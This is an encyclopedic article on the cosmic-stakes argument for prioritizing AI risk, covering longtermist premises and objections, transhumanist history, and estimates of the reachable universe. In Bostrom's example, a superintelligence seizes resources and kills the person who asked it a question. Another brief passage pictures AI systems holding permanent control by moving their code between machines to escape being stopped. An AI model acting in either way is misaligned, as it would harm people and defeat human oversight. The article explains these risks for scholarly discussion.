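# Cosmic Stakes as an Argument for Prioritizing AI Risk

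## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

According to the cosmic-stakes argument in moral philosophy, reducing the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) deserves priority over almost every other cause because the whole long-term future is at stake. A civilization starting from Earth might last for billions of years and spread to other stars, and badly built AI might end that prospect or permanently spoil it. The "cosmic endowment" is the matter and energy that such a civilization could eventually reach and use. Philosophers at Oxford, among them Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, did much to shape the argument's present form. It has spread largely through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

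### Parfit's three outcomes

A thought experiment from the Cold War is the usual starting point. The British philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He thought most people would say the larger gap is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed that the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

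If one counts deaths, this looks wrong. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the total war kills only 80 million more. Parfit was counting something else. The Earth will stay inhabitable for at least another billion years, he wrote, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If some people survive, the rest of human history can still happen. If nobody does, all of it is lost. He compared this possible history to a single day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. (Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, it comes to about 0.4 seconds.)

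Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If they never rebuilt anything, the two wars would be much closer in badness than he supposed. Bostrom (2013) quotes the passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and argues that one might expect even a completely collapsed civilization to rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail.

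Parfit thought that two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They would agree with him because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. So one can think extinction uniquely bad without adding up lives. But the second group's reasons don't grow with population in the same way, since a future with a million times as many people need not contain a million times as much great science. According to the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, an entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, the comparison has led many in the movement to work on preventing extinction.

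### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had. In flawed realization, it develops that technology, but in a dismal way that nobody can put right. In subsequent ruination, it develops the technology and has good prospects, but later loses them. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life originating on Earth, whatever its species. Under the second half of the definition, a world that AI systems ran forever on bad values would count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived in it.

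Large numbers in this literature are written as powers of ten. The raised number gives the number of zeros, so 10² is 100 and 10⁹ is a billion. A negative raised number marks a fraction, so 10⁻³ is one thousandth. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their raised numbers. Because the notation is so compact, large differences can look small. For example, 10¹⁶ is a hundred times larger than 10¹⁴.

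Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300 = £3, which is the average payout over a great many tickets, though no single ticket pays £3. Someone who goes by expected value alone will buy the ticket at £2 and refuse it at £4. The same calculation applies to lives. Suppose a rescue team can either save three people for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty. The expected number saved is three in the first case and five in the second, so the rule favours the gamble, even though it has a 90% chance of saving nobody.

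Greaves and colleagues then apply the rule to population. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years (10⁷ centuries) on Earth, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻³ = 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. Estimates that include other stars, or minds running on computers, are far larger.

Theories of population ethics differ on whether it would be a loss if those people never existed. On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being, so adding happy lives is good. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and a happy person who is never born has lost nothing. Parfit himself did not accept the total view, which implies what he named the Repugnant Conclusion: that a large enough population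 of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Ordinary appeals to think long-term about climate change or poverty cover decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists take seriously effects thousands or even millions of years ahead (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). Strong longtermism is the claim that these effects matter most in the most important decisions. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines this more precisely. In such decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and it does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The paper defines the far future as starting about a hundred years from now.

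A longtermist does not have to accept the cosmic-stakes argument. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, the best thing for the long-term future might be that later generations live better lives, in which case preventing extinction need not be especially valuable.

### Waste and stakes

The terms "astronomical waste" and "astronomical stakes" are often confused. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is concerned with the value lost while the universe's resources go unused. Each year that a civilization is delayed in using the energy of the stars, the good lives that energy could have supported are not lived. Astronomical waste is therefore a loss through delay, while "astronomical stakes" refers to the entire future that a catastrophe would forfeit.

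Delay loses far less value than existential catastrophe. The EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* uses the age of the universe, about ten billion years, as a rough guide to how fast its resources run down. That suggests a loss of one part in ten billion per year, or a billionth of all attainable value per decade of delay. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth of that value in expectation, a million times as much. The figure for delay is a loose guess, but it would have to be a million times too low to change which loss is larger. Bostrom's practical conclusion was maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

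Even people close to the subject confuse "astronomical waste" with "astronomical stakes". The researcher Carl Shulman, whom the EA Forum entry quotes, wrote in 2012 of the "expected Astronomical Waste" if an asteroid wiped out humanity, which is a matter of stakes. *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes* (EA Global, 2015) makes the opposite mistake, describing a talk with that title as being about what is lost when technology is delayed. The confusion can do harm because, for a technology that is both powerful and dangerous, worry about waste is a reason to hurry, while worry about stakes is a reason to be careful.

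### The six premises

With these terms the cosmic-stakes argument runs as follows:

1. The future could be vast.
2. Possible future lives count: neither their date nor the fact that they do not yet exist makes them matter less.
3. Their value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
4. We can change the probability that these lives come to exist and go well.
5. AI is a leading threat to them.
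6. We should act on expected value.

Therefore, reducing the risk from AI should take priority over causes whose benefits lie mainly in the near future.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give a similar "standard argument" for longtermism, in which AI is one technological danger alongside nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Their steps mostly concern the size of the risks and of the future, and they leave the moral premises largely implicit, whereas Bostrom states his as simplifying assumptions that one could relax.

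Greaves and colleagues combine the premises in an example in which £1 billion of grants could lower by 0.001% the chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless. With 10¹⁴ expected future people, the reduction is worth 10⁹ lives, or one life per pound. The best charities for people alive today save about four lives per £10,000. On these figures AI work does 2,500 times as much good per pound, even with the small, Earth-bound estimate of the future population. The weak point is the 0.001%, because Greaves and MacAskill, who use the same figure, concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much good AI safety spending does.

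Critics have attacked every premise. Some accept all the ethical premises but dispute the size of the future. If existential risk stays high century after century, humanity will probably not last long whatever anyone does about AI, and averting one catastrophe only slightly prolongs its survival. A common defence is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

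The premise that possible future lives count makes two claims: that people matter equally whenever they live, and that we have reason to bring good lives into existence. Greaves and colleagues support the first with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. It seems clear that one should save the two. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, resists the general principle, arguing that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. Person-affecting views conflict with the second claim. As Thornley describes them in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, they permit us to create people who would have good lives but don't require us to. On these views, human extinction loses most of its special badness.

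Some philosophers deny that value adds up across people. They hold, for instance, that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one death. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of these views, and that its supporters would do better to argue against them than to accommodate them. A milder alternative is that extra happy lives add value only up to some limit. Parfit examined a version with a limit for each period of time and found it untenable. Suffering surely has no such limit. If one person in ten billion in an enormous population had a life of misery, the outcome would therefore be very bad if everyone lived in the same century, because the value of happiness would reach its limit while the badness of suffering would not. Yet the outcome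 would be very good if the same lives were spread over many centuries. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

The premise that we can change the probabilities faces a more practical doubt. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the worry that far-future effects are so hard to predict that near-term effects determine the expected value. Greaves and colleagues respond by comparing the future to a golf ball that wind blows back and forth across a putting green. Nobody can predict where the ball will be in an hour unless it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is like such a hole, and a world controlled by AI systems may be too, because the systems could outlast any particular machine by moving their code to a new one.

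This persistence also distinguishes AI from the other threats. In many AI catastrophes, a large population exists either way, and the catastrophe affects how well its members live. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that the case for work on AI risk holds on most person-affecting views, even where the case for preventing extinction does not. Doubts about the AI premise usually concern how capable the systems will become, and how fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that forecasts of self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rest on implausible assumptions about growth. This is a serious objection to one route to catastrophe, but the premise could still hold if AI systems gained control over human affairs gradually.

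One objection to acting on expected value is that it leads to fanaticism, which in decision theory is the view that any modest sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Most people find this view hard to accept. Greaves and MacAskill treat most of their other simplifying assumptions as dispensable, but they allow that their argument may depend on how they treat very small probabilities.

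Someone who grants all six premises still has to get from what would be best to what people ought to do. Greaves and colleagues do this with the principle that morality requires an action if its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and it involves comparatively little extra sacrifice for the agent. The charge that cosmic stakes excuse harm to people alive now is mainly about this step. How much people should do if the conclusion holds is also open. Greaves and Tarsney think that the standard argument establishes only a "minimal" longtermism, on which philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to a few technological risks. That is compatible with the far future having no bearing on most decisions, and with there being no case for further spending once the world devotes, say, 2% of its economic output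 to these risks.

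## Transhumanist visions of space settlement and posthuman life

The premise that the future could be vast is older than the cosmic-stakes argument. Physicists, engineers and computer scientists developed it between about 1960 and 2000, and it was embraced by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. For most of this period transhumanists looked forward to settling space, and their manifestos contained no estimate of what humanity would lose by settling it late or never.

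### The machines and what they contributed

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization would surround its star with collectors and catch nearly all of its light. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Dyson wanted to know how astronomers might find such a civilization. The collectors would have to shed their waste heat as infrared radiation, so he proposed, in a passage that Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* quotes, that astronomers look for infrared sources as well as radio signals. His idea also gave later writers a way to roughly estimate a civilization's energy, by multiplying the known power that each star supplies by the number of stars the civilization can reach.

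People on Earth could not build enough ships to reach many stars, so the physicist Frank Tipler relied on von Neumann probes, which would fly to a star, mine local material, build copies of themselves and send the copies on. If each probe became two, 37 rounds of copying would produce over a hundred billion, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way by a low estimate. Travel time would then limit expansion, and the cost of the first launch would hardly matter. Tipler concluded that if any older civilization existed nearby, its probes would have arrived by now. The Belgrade astronomer Ćirković cites Tipler for the probes in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), but adds that even their keenest supporters do not regard them as the only way to expand.

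The roboticist Hans Moravec also expected machines to spread through space, and thought of them as humanity's descendants. Yet when Bostrom cites him in *Astronomical Waste*, he does so for technological forecasts and for a number, a low estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs. Anyone who wants to know how many digital minds a computer could hold needs such a number. (A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as an emulated human brain or a conscious AI.)

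The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. He described this "molecular nanotechnology" for general readers in *Engines of Creation* and in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). If the technology works, a civilization could take a planet apart and rebuild it as a computer. Bostrom cites *Nanosystems* at this point in his calculation.

Robert Bradbury, a participant in transhumanist mailing lists, combined Dyson's collectors with Drexler's nanotechnology. His "Matrioshka brain" is a set of computer shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on heat from the shell inside it. Bostrom uses Bradbury's estimate that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second. Multiplying this by the number of stars and dividing by the operations per second that one mind needs gives the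 number of minds those stars could support.

The population estimate scales with Bradbury's figure, so if the figure is a thousand times too high, the estimate is too. In a mailing-list reply to an admirer, Bradbury (1999) called his paper "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. He also agreed that larger brains bring diminishing returns, because signals cannot travel faster than light and a bigger structure thinks more slowly as a whole. This delay would limit a single enormous mind, but it matters much less for a count of human-sized minds, since each would occupy only a small part of the structure.

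### What posthuman flourishing meant

None of these proposals explains why a galaxy full of computers would be good. Transhumanists addressed that question in their moral writings, but they disagreed about what a good posthuman life would be. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines "posthumanity" as a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater physical and intellectual capacities than ours and much longer lives. This definition describes the beings' abilities but leaves open what they would do with them.

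The philosopher Max More envisioned growth without end. He led the Extropy Institute, a largely American group of programmers, scientists and libertarians whom The Observer (1995) described as devoted to fighting entropy and the heat death of the universe. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) put "Boundless Expansion" first among five principles. It called for more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the removal of every kind of limit on self-realization, and ended with "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end." The principle already headed the list in a 1992 version that the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted. More also argued that migration into space would increase the supply of energy and materials, so people would never need to limit growth on Earth.

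More defined "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, information, energy and several other things, but he gave it no units and did not propose adding it up across people. His ethics was strongly individualist. He rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole", and he was impatient with "doomsday predictions", chiefly those of environmentalists. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) renamed the first principle "Perpetual Progress" and kept the sentence about the universe. He also rejected plans for a perfect society. He thought that flourishing had no final state and that people would go on improving themselves in whatever direction they chose.

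In his 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the British philosopher David Pearce proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. Pearce has since revised the work. According to its current abstract, from BLTC Research, pain evolved because it helped genes spread. Engineers could replace it with "gradients of well-being", so that people would still feel better or worse as circumstances changed, and learn from the difference, but would never feel bad. Lifelong happiness beyond anything now possible could become hereditary.

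Pearce argues on utilitarian grounds, which brings him closer than More to the later calculations of cosmic stakes. But his ultimate goal is a world in which no experience is worse than neutral. A small population could meet that goal as well as one that filled the galaxy, so the goal by itself gives no reason to settle other stars. Pearce's link to Bostrom was organizational. According to the EA Forum entry on Pearce, the two founded the World Transhumanist Association together in 1998.

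The young American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at first denied that anyone could describe posthuman life. He had taken the idea of a "singularity" from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that our ways of predicting the future break down once minds greater than human exist. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that a passage of Vinge's had settled how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the Extropians' mailing list, explaining that it showed the futility of discussing life after the singularity. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

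In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the technologies, efforts and resources needed to reach the singularity, and proposed an institution to do the work. By 2001 he no longer thought it was enough to reach the singularity quickly, because it could turn out badly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a mind beyond the human level would benefit the world, and set out design features meant to make it benevolent.

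He also considered the life that might follow. *Singularity Fun Theory* addressed the worry that people with unlimited time would run out of things worth doing. He asked whether they would need artificial danger, or would have to alter their own minds until a thousand years of carving table legs seemed enjoyable. He argued that at least one kind of activity would stay fun in the ordinary sense. This matters to the cosmic-stakes argument because, if very long lives went stale, a billion years of life for one person would be worth far less than we would expect from its length.

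*Transhumanist Values*, which Bostrom drafted in 2001, takes the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living as its core value. He suggested that we may be unable to imagine much of what is worth having, just as chimpanzees cannot grasp human philosophy or friendship. He set three conditions for this exploration: global security, technological progress and wide access to its results. The first condition anticipates his work on catastrophe.

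*Letter from Utopia* (2008) puts the idea in literary form, as a letter to the reader from a possible future self whose life is too good for ordinary words for happiness to convey. It urges the reader to work to secure life against death, enlarge the mind and raise well-being. This future self may never exist if people today choose badly. The piece appeared five years after *Astronomical Waste*, so it cannot have been a source for the calculation there, but it shows the kind of life Bostrom hoped the future people counted in that paper would have.

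### Ćirković's estimate

A civilization can waste its future only if that future is limited, and for a time some physicists thought it might not be. In 1979 Dyson argued that life in an ever-expanding universe could last forever on a finite store of energy by growing colder and thinking ever more slowly. Around 1998 astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. This undermined Dyson's scheme, because an accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, below which cooling uses up energy. It also has a horizon, and nothing sent from Earth could ever reach places beyond it.

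Ćirković used a story to illustrate a practical consequence of this. The astronomers of an imaginary civilization believe that their universe offers unlimited prospects, and nobody is in a hurry. Then they discover that the expansion of their universe is accelerating and that their future is therefore finite, though still immensely long. Spending on interstellar travel rises, because a century's delay would not reduce an infinite total but does reduce a finite one, by an amount that can in principle be calculated.

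Ćirković assumed that advanced civilizations will want as many "observer-moments" as possible, a term he borrowed from Bostrom's work on reasoning about one's place among all observers. An observer-moment is a short stretch of one observer's experience. The total over a civilization's history is the integral of N(t) × σ(t) over time, where N(t) is the number of observers alive at time t and σ(t) is the number of moments each has per unit of time. The number of observers depends on the available energy, so the calculation starts with the energy that stars produce.

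He considered the Local Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. Stars turn usable energy into scattered light and heat, which is to say that they produce entropy, and a civilization that has not yet arrived cannot use what they burn in the meantime. With the intermediate figures filled in, the estimate runs as follows:

1. The stars of the supercluster shine with the light of at least 10¹² Suns. In a century they give off about 10⁴⁸ joules.
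2. Processing one bit of information has a minimum energy cost, which falls with temperature. At 2.73 kelvin, the present temperature of empty space, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. A century of starlight could therefore pay for about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits.
3. If the civilization puts a tenth of the energy to use, 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits remain.
4. Dyson had put the complexity of a human being at 10²³ bits. Dividing by this gives 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes lost per century of delay.

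The last step looks wrong. Dyson's 10²³ bits is his estimate of the entropy a human body produces during one moment of awareness, which he took to last about a second. A body that gives off 200 watts at 300 kelvin does produce roughly that much each second. The figure therefore covers one second of human life, and a life of eighty years contains about 2.5 billion seconds. Correcting for this reduces the loss to about 2 × 10³⁷ lifetimes per century, which is near the 10³⁸ that Bostrom calculated from computing power. A well-designed computer might run a mind on far less energy than a body uses, which would raise the number again.

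Ćirković called his estimate conservative. He had left out other processes that produce entropy, and he had rounded down the light of the supercluster. But he also assumed that humanity will eventually settle all of it, that no other technological civilization has arisen there, and that settlement will follow the same course whenever it begins. If only part of the supercluster turns out to be within reach, he wrote, one should scale the number down accordingly. Bostrom objected to the physics of the third step. No known technology comes anywhere near using the energy so efficiently, and for a figure meant as a lower bound he thought the assumption "radically unconservative". (He describes Ćirković as assuming that all the lost entropy could have been put to work, when the figure was a tenth. The objection holds for a tenth as well.)

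Ćirković wanted humanity to start settling space early, partly because of the risk of extinction. A civilization confined to one planet is easier to destroy than one spread over many stars, so waiting leaves it exposed for longer. He warned that humanity might already have lost a substantial part of its possible experience through excessive caution about space settlement.

### The turn towards catastrophe

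Bostrom had by then considered how humanity could fail to reach the same future. He presented an early version of *Existential Risks* in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology. Ćirković cites it as a preprint, so it came before his estimate of waste, although both appeared in 2002.

Bostrom sorted catastrophes by how they would make humanity miss out on the posthuman future. His four classes had more vivid names than the roughly equivalent ones he used later: "bangs" for extinction, "crunches" for permanent stagnation, "shrieks" for flawed realization and "whimpers" for subsequent ruination.

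Bostrom defined existential risk by lost potential, and because he measured that potential by posthumanity, some unexpected outcomes count as disasters. One of the crunches is "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult and people carry on much as before. Most people would not call that a catastrophe, but it fits his definition. He openly accepted the consequence that a humanity that never developed advanced technology would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster. Readers who do not share the transhumanists' hopes can still accept what he wrote about extinction, but they have much less reason to accept what he wrote about the crunches.

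The paper also lists the technologies expected to build the good future among the threats to it. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Someone might release tiny self-copying robots that consume the biosphere, and he thought these would be easier to make than a defence against them. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to an early version of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis.

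Space settlement itself was among the dangers. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a race to colonize space could burn up the "cosmic commons", since competition would favour whoever spent everything on sending out more probes. Bostrom also worried more broadly that, unless something restrained competition, posthumans who spent everything on growth would eventually crowd out those who spent part of their resources on things they enjoyed, such as play. The posthumans who remained might not even be conscious. More's principle of boundless expansion contains no protection against this. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, though Extropians would probably have disliked the idea.

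He subjectively estimated the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more, and wrote that even a 1% risk would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake. He nonetheless favoured developing superintelligence early, since it could help to control nanotechnology and its own dangers would have to be faced eventually. He also considered what follows if a desirable future must include the people alive today. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died first, and the 150,000 deaths that occurred every day were part of a disaster already under way. He did not settle whether to accept this view.

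In the paper, Bostrom wrote of an "enormous" loss without counting future lives, whereas Ćirković had an estimate of the loss and was mainly worried about delay. The two had published a paper on cosmology together in 2000, and each thanks the other in the papers discussed here. On 1 June 2002 the journal editor Mark Walker posted an announcement, *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (Walker, 2002), to the Extropians' list. It presented Ćirković's paper and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* as the first two contributions to an online symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. According to a footnote in Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the journal had previously been the *Journal of Transhumanism*. *Astronomical Waste*, published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, combined a count of lives with the concern about existential risk.

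The footnotes of the published version show fairly precisely which predecessors' work Bostrom used. The first cites Ćirković. Others cite Drexler on nanotechnology, Bradbury on the computing power of a star and Moravec on the brain, and a later group cites Vinge, Drexler and the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas on how soon such technologies might arrive. Dyson and Tipler do not appear, so any influence they had on the paper came through other writers. Pearce, More and Yudkowsky are also missing. The main calculation does not depend on their hopes, since Bostrom assumes only that future lives would be worth living, which he says people commonly assume about most lives today.

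## How many stars could be reached and how many lives they could support

Bostrom's 2003 estimate covered a single supercluster of galaxies. Later estimates cover the whole cosmic endowment, multiplying the number of stars a civilization from Earth could reach by the number of lives each star could support. Published counts of reachable stars range from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³. Estimates of lives per star vary by more than twenty powers of ten, mainly because some writers count biological humans and others count digital minds.

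### The limit that expansion sets

Accelerating expansion puts a horizon around Earth, and Ord (2021) calculates its distance in *The Edges of Our Universe*. On a map that stretches with space, galaxies keep their places and all distances are shown as they are today. A beam of light that leaves Earth now covers one light-year of this map in its first year. Once the universe has doubled in size, the beam covers only half a light-year of the map per year, and after the next doubling only a quarter.

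Under the standard model of cosmology, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. The beam will then cover half as much of the map during each doubling as during the one before, so its total distance is limited, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never passes 2. If the universe were already expanding at this rate, the beam could never cover more than 12 ÷ ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light-years of the map. The universe is now expanding somewhat faster than that, so Ord's full calculation gives a lower figure of 16.5 billion light-years.

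A signal or ship leaving Earth now could only ever reach places within 16.5 billion light-years, a region Ord calls the affectable universe. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the affectable universe makes up (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the observable universe. Astronomers can see galaxies in the rest because their light set out billions of years ago, but nothing that leaves Earth today will ever reach them. The affectable universe extends past the distance at which galaxies start receding faster than light, about 14.4 billion light-years, which is often mistaken for its edge. A beam can reach some galaxies beyond that distance because the space it has already crossed keeps expanding and carries it farther from Earth.

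Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. His figures for matter fit the bottom of that range best. He gives the region a total mass-energy of about 10⁵³ kilograms, of which 31% is matter, and 98% of that matter is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies. If the remaining 2% were all stars with his average mass of half the Sun's, there would be about 6 × 10²⁰ of them.

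The reachable region shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, but in roughly 150 billion years it will contain only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together.

### If dark energy is changing

The figure of 16.5 billion light-years depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Cosmologists describe dark energy by its pressure divided by its energy density, a number called w. In the standard model, w is always exactly −1, but Ord also considers other values. If w were between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate and the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. If w were below −1, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, which physicists call the Big Rip, and a civilization might have much less time. If w were above −1/3, the expansion would slow down, and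 there would be no limit on how many galaxies a traveller could reach given enough time.

When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, have since raised more doubt about whether w is exactly −1. *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy* (Macpherson and Valogiannis, 2026) reports that DESI's data, combined with observations of supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, conflict with the standard model at three to four standard deviations. It gives two to three for the six-year results of the Dark Energy Survey. If random error were the only source of error, a three-standard-deviation result would occur by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for five standard deviations before they announce a discovery.

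Abreu and Turner (2025), in *DESI Dark Secrets*, give the best-fitting formula as roughly w = −0.7 − (1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Under this formula, w is −0.7 today, passes −1/3 in about five billion years, when a reaches 1.37, and keeps rising to large positive values. If the formula held for ever, the acceleration would stop and Ord's boundary would not exist.

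There are good reasons not to extrapolate the formula that far. It is a straight line that cosmologists fit to the past, with no physical theory behind it. It makes the density of dark energy rise to a peak several billion years ago and then fall, which Abreu and Turner say matches no simple physical model. They tried physically based models, in which a field slowly loses energy, and found that these fit the DESI data no better than constant dark energy did. They call the evidence for changing dark energy "intriguing but not conclusive". Macpherson and Valogiannis tested whether clumps of matter could create a false signal. They placed 20 imaginary observers at random in a simulated universe and adjusted the distances to match constant dark energy on average. One of the 20 inferred a changing dark energy much like DESI's. Clumps of matter could therefore explain the DESI result, but 20 observers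 are too few to show how likely that is.

If the signal is real and acceleration ends, the endowment would grow, but Ord doubts that it would become infinite. Most matter may decay before travellers reach the more distant places, and in a large enough universe they would eventually meet other civilizations coming the other way. On present evidence, a change in dark energy is more likely to raise the number of reachable stars than to lower it. A Big Rip would lower it, but the fitted formula has w below −1 only in the past.

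### Launching the probes

Ord's boundary assumes travel at the speed of light, and ships are slower. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether a civilization not much more advanced than ours could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to look for machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature already does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform.

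The scheme starts on Mercury. Robots set up one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into more solar collectors. The new collectors power more mining, so growth is exponential. If each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors, the robots use up the planet in just over 31 years, most of it in the last four, and the collectors then surround the Sun.

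Electromagnetic guns powered by this swarm fire the probes straight at other galaxies rather than from star to star, because coasting for longer takes almost no extra energy and detours lose time while galaxies move out of reach. The guns accelerate the probes, so the probes need fuel only to brake. On arrival, each probe lands on an asteroid or planet and builds new collectors and copies of itself, and the copies spread through the galaxy.

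Braking is the hard part. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the self-copying payload weighs 30 grams. A nuclear fission rocket would need a starting mass of about 31 tonnes to stop that payload from half the speed of light. A fusion rocket would need more than a billion tonnes to stop it from 99% of the speed of light, so they switch to antimatter at that speed. Dust is also a danger. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so they assume that 40 probes are sent to each galaxy for one to be expected to survive.

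| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking engine | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Farthest galaxies reached (today's distance) | Galaxies reached | Time the swarm needs to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
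| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 40 | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The paper's title comes from the fusion row of the table. These times depend heavily on the 30-gram payload. The case for that payload is an analogy with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds an oak. But an acorn has soil, water and air, and an asteroid offers none of them in that form. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tonnes as an upper limit, based on a detailed 1980 design. With that payload, the fusion launch would use the swarm's whole output for 11,400 years, which is still very little on a cosmic scale. They concede that their claim to be cautious is weakest for the fission engine's efficiency, where a small shortfall would greatly reduce the speed from which a probe could stop.

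In the table, a probe launched at half the speed of light gets only about a quarter as far as light does, rather than half as far, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Ord notes that ships could stop along the way and accelerate again. They would then get half as far as light and cover an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion of his 20 billion galaxies. Most of the remaining gap between his counts and those in the table comes from faint galaxies, which Armstrong and Sandberg leave out.

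Much slower ships would greatly reduce the endowment. At 10% of light speed they could reach only a thousandth of the matter, and below about 0.2% they could not escape the Milky Way, which has some 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars. Ord also notes that ships would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies, which would be especially hard with living people on board. Even the estimates that count only biological lives therefore depend on machines arriving first and creating people there.

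### Rival civilizations

All these counts treat the reachable galaxies as empty. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) state explicitly that their figures depend on this assumption. They add that if we are living in a computer simulation that ends soon after superintelligence arrives, the apparent endowment "may be illusory".

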